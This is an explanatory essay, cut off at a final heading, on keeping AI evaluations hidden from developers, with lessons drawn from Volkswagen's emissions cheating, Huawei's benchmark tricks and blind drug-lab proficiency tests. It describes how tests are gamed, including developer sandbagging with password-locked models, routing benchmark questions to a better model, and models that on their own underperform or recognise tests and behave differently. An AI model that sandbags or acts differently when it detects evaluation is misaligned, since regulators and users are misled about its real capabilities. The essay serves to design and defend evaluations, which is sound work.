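# Keeping AI developers unaware of which evaluations are run on their models

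## What developers can learn about a test and what they can do with it

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or gives sound medical advice. The company that trains the model, its developer, runs many of these tests. Outside evaluators, including government bodies, nonprofits and firms that publish rankings, run others. Regulators, customers and developers use the results to decide whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs. A developer therefore has a stake in its model's score, and if it knows enough about a test, it can raise or lower that score without changing what the evaluator wanted to measure. Evaluators can guard against this by hiding some of the test from the developer, or even the fact that they are testing.

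### How an outside test runs

Some developers publish their models' weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. An evaluator can download such a model and test it on its own machines without the developer knowing. The weights of a closed model stay on servers that the developer controls, and everyone else uses the model through an API, an interface that lets a program send a prompt and receive the model's answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get only this "black-box" access, and for days rather than weeks.

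In a typical test, the evaluator and the developer first agree on dates and terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. The evaluator's program then sends questions to the developer's servers, which run the model and return its answers for the evaluator to score. The developer can see which account sent each request, when it was sent, the prompt and the model's answer. Encrypting the connection doesn't hide the prompts from the developer, because the server has to decrypt them before the model can read them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, therefore describe the ordinary API as exposing the questions to the model's owner in plain text. The evaluator keeps the scoring rule, but a developer that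 has every question and answer can often score the test itself.

Developers also keep records. By default, OpenAI stores logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days. It also holds account, usage and billing data, but it does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. Anthropic keeps prompts and responses from its most capable models for at least 30 days because some misuse shows only across many requests, according to its page *Covered Models*. A customer can ask for zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and responses. OpenAI grants it case by case, while Anthropic generally doesn't offer it for these models, apart from a temporary option for eligible customers. The promise covers only the content of requests, so the developer still knows which account sent them, how many it sent and when.

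Zero data retention is also only a promise by the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) found it unclear whether outside evaluators get zero data retention, or whether anyone could check that a developer honours it. Evaluators have responded in different ways. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on a well-known set of abstract reasoning puzzles, demands zero data retention from every provider under its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*. It still calls the puzzles it sends them "Semi-Private" because some may leak. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with compulsory retention, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* in the newsletter The Batch. Scale AI runs leaderboards on undisclosed questions and, by default, ranks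 a model only if none of its developer's models has been given those questions before.

### Four ways to game a test

Teaching to the test means improving a score without a matching improvement in what the test is meant to measure. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 questions about drug interactions, and the developer finds them in its logs and trains its next model on them with the correct answers. The score rises from 60% to 95%, but a pharmacist who asks about any other pair of drugs gets advice no better than before. Sometimes the scoring rule is all the developer needs. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a classifier that the evaluator will judge by its true positive rate. If the classifier is a filter for harmful posts, that rate is the share of harmful posts it catches, so a filter that flags every post scores 100%.

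Selective patching happens after a test, when a developer fixes only the specific failures the test found. For example, an evaluator finds thirty prompts that get a chatbot to write convincing phishing emails posing as a bank, and the developer trains the model to refuse those thirty. The model passes the retest but will still write the email if asked to pose as a tax office instead. Selective patching can be hard to tell from honest repair, which starts from the same thirty prompts but fixes whatever made them work.

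Sometimes a developer wants its model to score badly. Imagine that a company has promised to add expensive security once a model solves half of an evaluator's hacking tasks, and its new model solves 60%. The tasks all open with the same line of setup text, so the company trains the model to do worse whenever that line appears, and the evaluator reports 35%. This is developer sandbagging. Researchers more often use "sandbagging" for something the model does on its own initiative. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) defines it as a model intentionally underperforming to avoid the restrictions that a high score would trigger. Both kinds mislead the regulator in the same way, but they have different culprits and require different remedies. A technique for developer sandbagging already exists. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes "password-locked" models, which researchers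 train to underperform unless a password appears in the input. A developer could add the password to every customer's request and leave it out of the evaluator's.

The last trick, the version swap, is to give the evaluator a different model from the one users get. For example, an evaluator might test a cautious companion chatbot in May and find that it never encourages users' delusions, and in June the developer might release a chattier version under the same name that does. A provider could also swap models request by request. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could compare incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, send the matches to the genuine model and send everything else to a cheaper one. The paper presents this as a threat model and doesn't identify a provider that does it, but the routing involved is ordinary. The Batch's article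 describes how Claude Fable 5 handed some test tasks over to a weaker model midway, a safety measure that the system recorded in a separate log event and not in the response. Outsiders would have trouble detecting a covert swap. The statistical check in *API-TAIL* (2026) needs only returned text from the provider, but the auditor must have the advertised model's weights for comparison, which rules out closed models.

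### What an evaluator can hide

Teaching and patching depend on the contents of a test. A developer that wants to sandbag or swap versions has a different need, which is to tell the evaluator's requests from everybody else's. It therefore matters which facts an evaluator hides, and there are at least seven:

- that a test is taking place
- when it runs
- who runs it
- what subject it covers
- the questions
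- the scoring, meaning the answer key, the rule for matching answers to it, and the way single marks add up to a total
- the results

Developers can know that a test exists and what it covers without knowing enough to game it. The date and subjects of the SAT, the American college admission test, are public, but its questions are supposed to stay secret. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues similarly recommend keeping an AI test's questions and scoring private while publishing what it measures and the evidence that it does so. They add that AI tests need stricter secrecy because students forget most of the questions they see, whereas an API receives the full text.

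A content-blind evaluation is a declared test whose questions, answers or scoring are hidden from the developer. A covert evaluation hides the fact that a test is taking place by looking like ordinary use, but its questions still pass through the developer's servers with all the other traffic.

The table shows the effect of hiding each fact from a developer who knows the others. Entries marked R are based on reasoning alone, and entries marked E have some evidence to support them.

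| Hidden from the developer | Teaching to the test | Selective patching | Developer sandbagging | Version swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a test is taking place | Partly: no reason to single out these prompts (R) | Yes, until the evaluator publishes (R) | Yes, unless the prompts look like a test (R) | Yes, unless the prompts look like a test (R) |
| When it runs | No (R) | No (R) | Partly: must weaken the model for longer (R) | Partly (R) |
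| Who runs it | No (R) | No (R) | Partly: cannot pick out the account (R) | Partly: cannot pick out the account (R) |
| Subject | Partly: must spread its effort (R) | No (R) | Partly: must weaken more skills (R) | No (R) |
| Questions | Yes (E) | Yes (R) | Partly: can still weaken a whole subject (R) | Partly: can still go by account (R) |
| Scoring | Partly (R) | No (R) | Partly: cannot aim just below a threshold (R) | No (R) |
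| Results | Partly: no feedback between attempts (R) | Partly: can mark the answers itself (R) | No (R) | No (R) |

Truong and colleagues cite a check on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, which solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. This suggests that the score on the older problems depended heavily on memorization, and that using questions that weren't in a model's training data removes that advantage. The check is weak evidence about deliberate cheating, since old problems can get into training data by accident.

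Truong and colleagues review an economic model of scoring in which a principal tells an agent that the weights on its performance measures will be chosen at random from two sets. The agent then has to spread its effort over several measures. This can work better than the best fully open scheme, provided that the agent dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the principal does. It is unclear whether AI companies fit these assumptions.

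Many entries are marked "partly" because the developer can still sandbag, but only in a way that hurts its own business. If it can't tell when the test runs or from which account, it would have to weaken the model for everyone all the time, including its paying customers. I expect that to deter a company more than any rule about logs.

### The mutual privacy problem

Hiding information about a test from the developer is difficult because the developer has a fair reason to look. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something that the other has reason to keep private.

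In the paper's notation, M is the model owner and E is the evaluator, and I_M and I_E are the sets of all information each holds. "Information" here includes datasets, access to the model, and assurances that a statement is true. Each side has a private set, P_M ⊂ I_M and P_E ⊂ I_E, which it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set, R_M ⊂ I_E and R_E ⊂ I_M, which it needs from the other for the evaluation. A privacy problem exists if one side needs something the other wants to keep private, meaning P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ or P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅. The problem is mutual if both intersections are non-empty.

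The paper explains P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ as the case where the owner "wishes to know something that the evaluator would like to keep private". By the paper's own definitions, that case is P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅, and P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ means that the evaluator needs something the owner wants to keep private. The slip doesn't affect the definition, because the paper adds "or vice-versa".

Take a test of a closed model on biology questions:

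- The developer knows {weights, training data, version number} and wants to keep P_M = {weights, training data} private.
- The evaluator knows {questions, scoring rule, security practices} and wants to keep P_E = {questions, scoring rule} private.
- The evaluator needs R_E = {training data, version number}, to check that its questions were not in the training data and that the public gets the same model.
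- The developer needs R_M = {questions, security practices}, to check that the evaluator stays within the agreed bounds and guards what it learns.

Then P_M ∩ R_E = {training data} and P_E ∩ R_M = {questions}, so each side wants to keep private something the other asks for. Neither side asks for the weights or the scoring rule in this test, so those cause no conflict. Testing through the ordinary API favours the developer, which receives the questions without handing over any training data. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators have little leverage to change this, because most outside testing is voluntary and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse.

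One objection to this privacy is that developers know their own models best and could help evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who said, after an early outside audit, that they could have made it more successful had they known more about the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more access and information, though evaluators would still have to rediscover some of what developers know. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, asks for regular technical discussions with the developer before and during a test, and for guarantees that the developer will not log the test. This combination seems workable for keeping the questions private, but it doesn't help an evaluator that wants to hide that it is running a test.

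### Who is blind to what

A test can be hidden from the developer (developer-blind) or from the model (model-blind), and achieving one does not guarantee the other. A company may have signed a contract for a test even though nothing in the prompts reveals the test to the model. A covert evaluator may keep a test secret from the company but send a puzzle so artificial that the model recognises it as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

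An evaluator-blind test protects against a different weakness, the tester's own expectations. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models, some trained to underperform and the rest decoys, and a second team had to work out which were which. Only the second team was blind, as the first had full information about the models it had made.

Trask and colleagues use "double-blind" differently from drug trials, where it means that neither patient nor doctor knows who got the real drug. They use it for a test inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, where the developer cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the weights. Both know that the test is happening, and both approve the code before it runs.

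A developer that knows about a test does not need software to detect it. Bucknall and colleagues make this point by comparing AI developers with Volkswagen, whose cars had to detect from the steering wheel and the speed that they were in a laboratory. AI developers usually know of every test and control the system throughout. Without that knowledge, a developer that wanted to cheat would have to build detection into the product, as Volkswagen did.

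## Volkswagen cars and Huawei phones that recognised their tests

Volkswagen put test-detecting software in the engine computers of about 11 million diesel cars, roughly 500,000 of them in the United States. The software turned the cars' pollution controls on during official emissions tests and off in ordinary driving, when the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog. Volkswagen began fitting the software with its 2009 models and admitted to it in September 2015, according to *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (Daly and Krisher, 2015).

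### The signs of a laboratory test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested passenger cars only on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The main schedule, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 17.8 km and reaches a top speed of 91 km/h. Manufacturers know the required speed at every second because they run the test themselves when they apply to sell a new model.

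In its notice of violation to Volkswagen, the EPA listed four things that the software checked: the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a laboratory test, the car runs for half an hour without anyone turning the wheel, and its speed follows a fixed schedule from the moment the engine starts. The air pressure stays constant, although on a real road it changes with every hill. Any one of these conditions could also occur in normal driving, as when a car keeps its wheel still on a straight motorway, but an ordinary trip is unlikely to combine them all.

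Volkswagen's software could tell a test from ordinary driving because the EPA always tested cars in the same way. Before 2015 the agency already chose some used cars at random for its laboratory in Michigan, and manufacturers had to test others that customers had driven. Neither programme showed a problem with the Volkswagens, because the software recognised the test whichever car was chosen.

### Three cars on the road in California

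European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road exceeded their nitrogen oxide limits by an average of four to seven times. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit that advises governments, hired West Virginia University to find out how cars built for the stricter American limits would do. The university's engineers weren't looking for fraud when they exposed the gap.

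*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the university's team rented two diesel cars from separate agencies and got a third from a private owner, so no manufacturer could prepare them. The team checked each car for fault codes and found none. It then drove the cars with a portable measuring system on board, a scaled-down laboratory instrument the size of a couple of shoe boxes (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). The five routes were a motorway, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road that climbs about 1,000 metres. One car also went from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 km. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, put two of the cars through the official cycle in its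 own laboratory.

The table gives average nitrogen oxide emissions as multiples of the US limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre, calculated from Thompson and colleagues' measurements.

| Drive | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory cycle | 0.5 | 0.4 | not tested |
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
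| City, San Diego | 34 | 16 | not tested |
| City, San Francisco | not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

Thompson and colleagues sum this up as 15 to 35 times the limit for Car A and 5 to 20 times for Car B. They did not name the makes, but WVU Today later confirmed that both high emitters were Volkswagens. The real gap between laboratory and road emissions may be even larger than the table shows, because the laboratory cycle includes a cold start, which normally raises emissions, while the road drives all began with a warm engine.

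Even in road tests, the results depended a lot on the drive chosen. Car B averaged six times the emissions limit on the Seattle trip, but stayed below it on flat stretches with the cruise control set to 120 km/h. A team that tested the car only on those stretches would have passed it. AI evaluators risk the same mistake if their realistic test covers only one kind of use.

Thompson and colleagues also couldn't explain the gap. Cars B and C used the same type of cleaning system, which injects a urea solution into the exhaust, and the researchers offered several innocent reasons why B did so much worse. Its catalyst might be too small, for example, or Volkswagen might have set the system to inject less fluid so that drivers could refill it less often. The researchers didn't suggest that the car was recognising the laboratory, and they warned against generalising from three cars.

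Finding the cause of the gap took another 16 months. According to Daly and Krisher, the EPA and CARB took the results to Volkswagen in May 2014, and the company recalled the cars late that year, with little improvement. It confessed only after both regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale. Few AI evaluators have comparable power. A nonprofit that found a similar gap in a chatbot could publish it, but if the developer blamed an innocent technical cause, the nonprofit could not hold up sales while it waited for a better explanation.

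### Secret drives in America, published rules in Europe

Critics called the EPA's tests predictable and outdated, and a senator said the agency had been "asleep at the switch". Christopher Grundler, who ran its transportation office, answered that diesel passenger vehicles produced far less than 1% of the nitrogen oxides and other pollutants emitted by all vehicles. He said the EPA had the equipment to test on the road and had used it on heavy trucks, which produced most of the pollution.

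On 25 September 2015, a week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA (2015) wrote to manufacturers that, in addition to the standard tests, it might test any vehicle for defeat devices under conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use. A defeat device, in emissions law, is a feature that weakens pollution controls in normal driving that the official test doesn't cover. The agency gave no speeds, routes, temperatures or durations for the new tests. *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal* (Cook, 2015) quotes EPA's Grundler on whether manufacturers would learn what the tests were: "They don't need to know." The agency warned them only that approval might take longer and that cars might pick up extra mileage, and reminded them that they had to hand over production cars on request.

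This is a fairly pure content-blind test. Manufacturers know that the EPA will test their cars, what it will measure and what the limit is, and the only thing they don't know is which drive it will use. Withholding this is fair because the law already requires the emissions controls to work in normal driving, so a manufacturer that complies has nothing to gain from knowing which normal drive the agency will pick.

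The EPA credits the new tests with uncovering defeat devices in Volkswagen's larger 3.0-litre diesels and in vehicles from two other companies. The agency found at least eight undisclosed software functions in about 101,000 Jeeps and Ram pickups made by Fiat Chrysler, according to EPA's *Learn About FCA Violations*. Fiat Chrysler settled for a civil penalty of $305 million. Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, settled similar allegations over about 250,000 vehicles for $875 million. EPA's *Daimler AG and Mercedes-Benz USA, LLC Clean Air Act Settlement FAQs* (2021) reports that the vast majority of manufacturers passed.

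The penalties make the evidence that secrecy helped look stronger than it is. In Daimler's case, the EPA also sent the company requests for information, and CARB, which had announced expanded tests on the same day as the EPA, used methods it had developed specifically for the Daimler vehicles, according to CARB's *Daimler settles high-emitting diesel violations*. More importantly, the cars came from the 2009 to 2016 model years, so engineers had designed nearly all of them before the letter went out, and a new drive would have caught those cars even if the EPA had published it that morning. Secrecy matters for the next generation of cars, whose designers could otherwise program the software to recognise the new drives too. The EPA evidently agrees, since it speaks of constantly adjusting its protocols "in ways that manufacturers cannot anticipate". The high pass rate is consistent with this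 deterring cheating, but also with most companies never having meant to cheat.

Thompson and colleagues report that a working group set up by the European Commission narrowed the choice to two methods. One kept the car in the laboratory but had a computer generate a random driving cycle for each test. The other sent the car out on the road with portable equipment. Europe adopted the road test alongside its laboratory test. The published rules define a valid trip, including the mix of town, country and motorway driving and the permitted range of temperature and altitude, but the route, traffic and weather can vary between tests within those limits.

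The process was also open, with a working group that included outside stakeholders. Some of them supplied European road data to ICCT (2014) for a study of 15 diesel cars over 97 trips. Grundler seems to have had mixed views of the result. Fortune (2016) reported that in September 2016 he told a European Parliament committee that the new rules were far from enough. A few days later, in DW's *EU has learned from Volkswagen scandal* (2016), he called the new tests and a planned reform of the approval process "steps in the right direction".

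With published rules, any laboratory can repeat the test and manufacturers can check their own cars, but manufacturers also know which conditions the test excludes. If the rules only cover driving below a certain altitude, a manufacturer could reduce its cars' emissions controls above it. The EPA's unannounced drives have no published limits to exploit, but outsiders have to trust the agency to choose sensible drives.

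AI evaluators can use the European method when they can generate questions in bulk. If an evaluator publishes a program that writes bookkeeping problems with new companies, currencies and errors each time, a developer can study the program for as long as it likes, but about the only way to raise its model's score is to make the model better at that kind of bookkeeping. The method works less well when experts have to write each question by hand, as they do for many tests of dangerous knowledge. There are then too few questions for variety to protect the test, so the evaluator has to keep them secret.

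### The same benchmark under another name

The West Virginia team compared results from a laboratory and a mountain road, which differ in many ways. People who test computer hardware can make a cleaner comparison by changing only a program's name. In 2001, reviewers at the website HardOCP did this with Quake III, a shooting game then commonly used to test the speed of graphics cards. They changed "Quake" to "Quack" inside the program, and an ATI card ran the altered copy more slowly. ATI's driver had been checking for the game's name and, when it found the name, lowering the picture quality to gain speed.

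UL, a safety certification company, did much the same with phones in 2018. It owns 3DMark, a benchmark program that rates phones by how fast they draw demanding 3D scenes. Anyone can download the public version, but UL also keeps a private version that manufacturers can't get. The two versions run identical tests, but the public one gave scores up to 47% higher on several Huawei phones, according to UL Benchmarks' *UL delists Huawei phones with suspect benchmark scores*. *UL Delists Huawei Devices Due To Inaccurate Benchmarks* (Frumusanu, 2018) attributes the difference to Huawei's software. The software held the phones to about 4 to 4.5 watts in games and other 3D work, which is a reasonable way to stop a phone overheating, but it exempted a list of benchmark programs.

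The two versions set the same tasks, so comparing their scores rules out most other explanations. Suppose a phone scores 4,410 on the public version and 3,000 on the private one. The chip, screen and scenes are the same, so if the gap persists over repeated runs at the same temperature, the phone must be treating the two programs differently. Thompson and colleagues couldn't rule out a small catalyst in this way. But their drives measured what the cars emitted in real use, whereas a private benchmark measures performance only on its own scenes. If 3DMark's scenes were unlike any real game, both versions would mislead a buyer equally.

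The method catches a phone that recognises the program by its name, but it would miss one that recognised the scenes themselves, because that phone would speed up for both versions and UL would see no gap. The private version is also useful only while it stays private, since Huawei could have added it to the list as easily as any other program.

Huawei wasn't alone. UL Benchmarks' *UL delists Oppo phones with suspect benchmark scores* reports that UL found scores inflated by up to 41% on phones from Oppo, another Chinese company, and removed a phone that had ranked fourth on one of its lists. The makers of 3DMark had delisted Samsung and HTC devices for similar tricks in 2013, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei P20 Pro and other models get delisted from benchmark app*. Engadget's *Huawei was caught cheating on phone benchmarks* quotes a Huawei executive, Wang Chenglu, defending the practice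 on the ground that "others do the same testing". That is a poor excuse, but it plausibly explains the incentive, because once several rivals inflate their scores, an honest company falls in the rankings even if its phone is just as good.

Huawei planned to give its customers access to a speed-boosting mode. A score from that mode would at least describe performance a buyer could get, even if the phone ran hotter. The day after the delisting, the two companies promised to develop future tests together, as UL Benchmarks' *UL and Huawei issue joint statement about benchmark optimization* (2018) records. Such cooperation is a sensible way to make a benchmark realistic, but if UL also shared its private version with Huawei, that version would no longer be a reliable check on whether phones were recognising the test.

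An AI evaluator could copy UL's design by sending the same questions twice, once from its usual account and once from an account that the developer can't link to it. Suppose a model solves 60% of 200 hacking tasks for the known account and 80% for the unknown one. The difference is more than four standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce, so something in the system is treating the accounts differently. Equal scores would prove less, because the developer might be matching the questions themselves, as a phone might match the scenes. The developer would also have two copies of the questions in its logs.

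### A hosted model needs no detector

Volkswagen needed software that could detect a test and cheat automatically, because the company couldn't intervene once it had sold the cars. The West Virginia team that tested two of them didn't need to be especially secretive about its plans, because even if Volkswagen had heard about the drives, it would have had trouble reaching cars that already belonged to a rental agency and a private owner.

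The developer of a hosted model keeps control of it during testing, and can change what the evaluator's account receives on the morning of the test and change it back in the evening. An unpredictable driving schedule would have defeated Volkswagen's software, but unpredictable questions don't stop a developer that recognises the evaluator by its account. The evaluator may therefore need to hide its identity as well as its questions.

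In the car cases, the evidence was in the product. Regulators could buy a six-year-old Mercedes, test it on rollers and find the software that Daimler had installed at the factory. But a developer that gives an evaluator special treatment may leave no trace in the model. Any traces would be in server settings, internal messages and the memories of the staff who made the change. An investigator would need access to the company to find them, much as the EPA had to send Daimler information requests.

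Bucknall and colleagues suggest a modest remedy for version swaps: give each version of a model an arbitrary identifier that shows whether two people are using the same one without revealing how it works. They note that a developer might resist even this, because the qualities that make a model sell may also make it do worse in an audit, so a company can profit from showing different versions to customers and auditors. If the developer issues the identifiers, users and auditors also have to trust that they are accurate, unless somebody else can check them against the model that is actually running.

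Models with published weights are much more like cars, because the developer can't interfere once an evaluator has downloaded a copy. To cheat, the developer would have to hide the trick in the weights before release, for instance by password-locking the model. Like Volkswagen, it would then risk being caught years later, because every copy would contain the evidence and anyone could look for it.

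### Ferrara's defeat devices

Ferrara's *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) proposes to treat the gaming of AI tests as the same offence that Volkswagen committed. On this account a defeat device has three elements, and all of them must be present:

- a discriminator, which picks up some property of the input that marks it as a test
- a concealed swap, meaning a change in behaviour that depends on that detection
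- a gap between test and ordinary use, in the system's favour, on the criterion that the test officially applies

Volkswagen's Car A meets all three. Its software monitored the steering wheel and the other signs of a test, and secretly changed how the engine ran. Emissions were 0.022 grams per kilometre in the laboratory and between 0.6 and 1.5 on the road.

Ferrara separates the criterion a test states from the one it intends. The cars met the stated criterion, low emissions on the rollers, but defeated the intended one, which was to show accurately how much they pollute. Because of this distinction, the definition also covers sandbagging, where the favourable result is a low score. A model that deliberately does badly on a hacking test meets the stated condition for release but defeats the test's purpose, which is to find out what the model can do.

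The definition excludes a safety filter that openly refuses a request because it looks like an attack, since the filter conceals nothing. It also excludes a model that simply does worse on unfamiliar questions, because such a model has no discriminator. Car C, whose emissions were close to the limit in town and nearly ten times the limit on the mountain, may be an example of the latter, since a long climb is hard on any diesel engine.

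American law defines defeat devices more broadly than Ferrara, who describes them as components that detect test conditions. Under the EPA's definition, any design feature that makes emissions controls less effective in normal driving can be a defeat device, whether or not it detects a test. There are exceptions, such as features that protect the engine from damage, and manufacturers have to disclose these features when they apply for approval. If Car C's maker had deliberately turned the controls down on steep roads, the EPA could have demanded a justification without showing that the car could detect a test. This seems the better rule for AI developers, because a regulator would rarely be able to prove what a developer's system had detected. The regulator could instead require developers to list every rule that makes their servers treat some requests differently. That list would include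 the fallback that passed some of Claude Fable 5's test tasks to a weaker model, which is a legitimate safety measure, but a rule that applied only to an evaluator's account would be hard to explain.

Ferrara's three elements fit developers well when a developer builds test recognition into its system. A password-locked model is clearly a defeat device, and so is a router that sends known benchmark questions to a better model. The elements fit Ferrara's own leading example less well. In April 2025 Meta entered a chat model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by head-to-head comparisons, and it briefly came second. The Llama-4 Maverick that Meta released to the public was a different model. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, tightened its rules and said that Meta had misread its policy. Ferrara counts the routing of LMArena's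 questions to the experimental version as the discriminator. "Version swap" is a more exact description, because Meta had entered the model itself and had no need to detect anything. The concealment is also open to argument, since the word "Experimental" was in the model's name.

Contamination, or training on benchmark questions, is an even harder case. Ferrara classes it as a defeat device because models give better answers to questions they remember. That is fair if a company does it on purpose, but test questions also get into training data by accident, and a model that has memorised some answers has no separate mode of behaviour for tests. Ferrara chose the term partly because it denotes a violation of the law, which is a good reason not to apply it to accidental contamination.

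The definition deliberately leaves out intent, so it also covers models that learn in training to recognise tests and behave differently in them, without anyone having planned it. Ferrara calls these devices "emergent", as opposed to "engineered", and argues that some current models already contain them. The definition works as a description of behaviour, because an evaluator sees the same gap either way, but it's more awkward as a basis for liability. Ferrara wants AI law to adopt emissions law's strict liability, which would make a company responsible whether or not it meant to cheat. Fiat Chrysler could have listed its eight undisclosed functions, because an engineer wrote each of them. No one can write such a list for habits that a model picked up in training, so a disclosure rule would miss them. Developers could still have a duty to look for such habits and report what they find.

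For detection, Ferrara proposes a systematic version of what UL did with its private copy. The evaluator keeps the task the same and varies one possible giveaway at a time, such as the format of the question, the technical data sent with it or hints about who is asking, to find which one changes the model's behaviour. This will catch a model that reacts to the wording of a test, even if its developer knows about the evaluation. It will catch a developer that reacts to the account only if some of the questions come from an account that the developer takes for an ordinary customer's.

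## Drug-testing laboratories sent disguised samples

In proficiency testing, an examiner can add a known amount of cocaine to clean urine, send it to a drug-testing laboratory and compare the laboratory's report with the amount added. Accredited forensic laboratories must take such tests, and most of the samples are labelled as tests. An examiner can also disguise a sample as an ordinary patient's, with an invented name and the usual paperwork, so that the laboratory handles it alongside real samples.

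The laboratory doesn't know what either sample contains, so a labelled sample is a content-blind test and a disguised one is a covert test. Laboratory scientists call them "open" and "blind". An examiner who sends both kinds to the same laboratory can see how much better it works when it knows somebody is checking. UL made a similar comparison for phones with two copies of 3DMark, but a phone runs the two copies differently only if somebody has programmed it to, while laboratory staff may take extra care without meaning to cheat.

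### Thirteen laboratories in 1981

In 1981 the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) tried both kinds of sample on 13 laboratories that tested urine for 262 methadone clinics. These clinics prescribe methadone to people addicted to heroin and have to test patients' urine to check that they are taking the methadone and staying off heroin. The CDC sent the laboratories hundreds of urine samples containing these and other drugs, including amphetamines, cocaine and codeine. Hansen, Caudill and Boone published the results in the medical journal JAMA in 1985 as *Crisis in Drug Testing*.

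The laboratories averaged 98% accuracy on labelled samples (ranging from 76% to 100%) but only 69% on disguised ones (ranging from 11% to 100%), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soaring Demand Erodes Drug-Test Labs' Efficiency* (1986). The average error rate was about 15 times as high when the laboratories didn't know they were being tested. Only six of the 13 did acceptable work on methadone, the one drug that every patient was supposed to have in their urine. Only one or two did acceptable work on barbiturates, amphetamines, cocaine, codeine and morphine.

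The labelled scores show that the laboratories' staff and instruments could find the drugs, but the clinics got results closer to the 69%. A toxicologist at California's health department told the Los Angeles Times that a laboratory with one outstanding chemist will give that chemist the test samples. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (2025) describes laboratories measuring a test sample several times and reporting the average, although they measure a real sample only once. According to anecdotes, some laboratories also stop their other work to recalibrate their instruments for a test.

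Extra care with known test samples may not explain the whole gap, because a disguised sample also goes through more of the laboratory's routine. A clerk might enter it under the wrong name or a technician might swap it with another sample, and a labelled sample in its own box avoids some of these risks. For a clinic, a swapped sample is as bad as a careless measurement, but the 29-point gap may overstate the effect of knowing about a test.

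Peter Bensinger, a former head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration who by then co-owned a drug-abuse consulting firm, objected that the results were out of date. Bensinger said laboratories had become more likely to confirm a positive result with a second test and more careful about contamination and mix-ups. Boone agreed that they had improved since 1981 but would have been surprised if the gap had closed, because laboratories of all types had historically done worse on disguised samples. Boone admitted having no current data, "just suspicions". The newspaper contacted 35 companies and found only two, DuPont and Southern California Edison, that were collecting such data by sending disguised samples to the laboratories testing their employees.

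### The same blood sent twice

Later studies also found a gap, but a less alarming one. *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988) described a pilot study of 50 commercial laboratories that had volunteered. The researchers added drugs to clean urine at the concentrations that casual use would produce, left some samples clean, and sent them out both labelled and disguised. The laboratories apparently missed more drugs in the disguised samples, but the researchers had significant difficulty carrying out the disguised tests and comparing the two sets of results. A laboratory could, for example, appear to miss codeine in a disguised sample only because the order form didn't list it.

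Blood lead tests allow a clearer comparison because laboratories report a number, so the examiner can see how far off each result is. In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) sent portions of up to 72 batches of blood to as many as 42 certified laboratories. Each laboratory received portions of the same batches twice, once as labelled tests and once disguised as patients' blood. A result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target, whichever was larger. The laboratories gave unacceptable results for 4.5% of the labelled samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones.

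Repeating measurements could account for a gap of this size. Suppose a laboratory's readings scatter at random around the true value with a standard deviation of 3 micrograms. A single reading then misses by more than 4 micrograms about 18% of the time. Averaging n readings divides the standard deviation by √n, so the rate falls to 6% for the average of two readings and 2% for the average of three. A laboratory that ran its labelled samples two or three times and its patients' samples once would produce roughly what Parsons and colleagues found, even with the same staff and machine. But real errors aren't all random, and two of the laboratories had gross discrepancies that called for further investigation.

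In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories had significantly different results on the labelled and disguised samples, when about one would be expected to by chance. Six of the 13 might still have passed on the disguised samples. Seven laboratories passed on the labelled samples but would have failed on the disguised ones, because fewer than 80% of their results on those were acceptable.

Parsons and colleagues conclude that most of the differences were clinically insignificant and unlikely to affect whether a laboratory passed. That is fair for most laboratories, since 15 of the 22 would probably have got the same verdict whether the samples were labelled or disguised. But a regulator that relied on labelled samples would have approved seven laboratories that did not meet its standard on samples disguised as patients' blood. The researchers suggest using disguised samples occasionally as a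 deterrent, which seems about right because the effect is real but usually small.

### Fake cases in Houston

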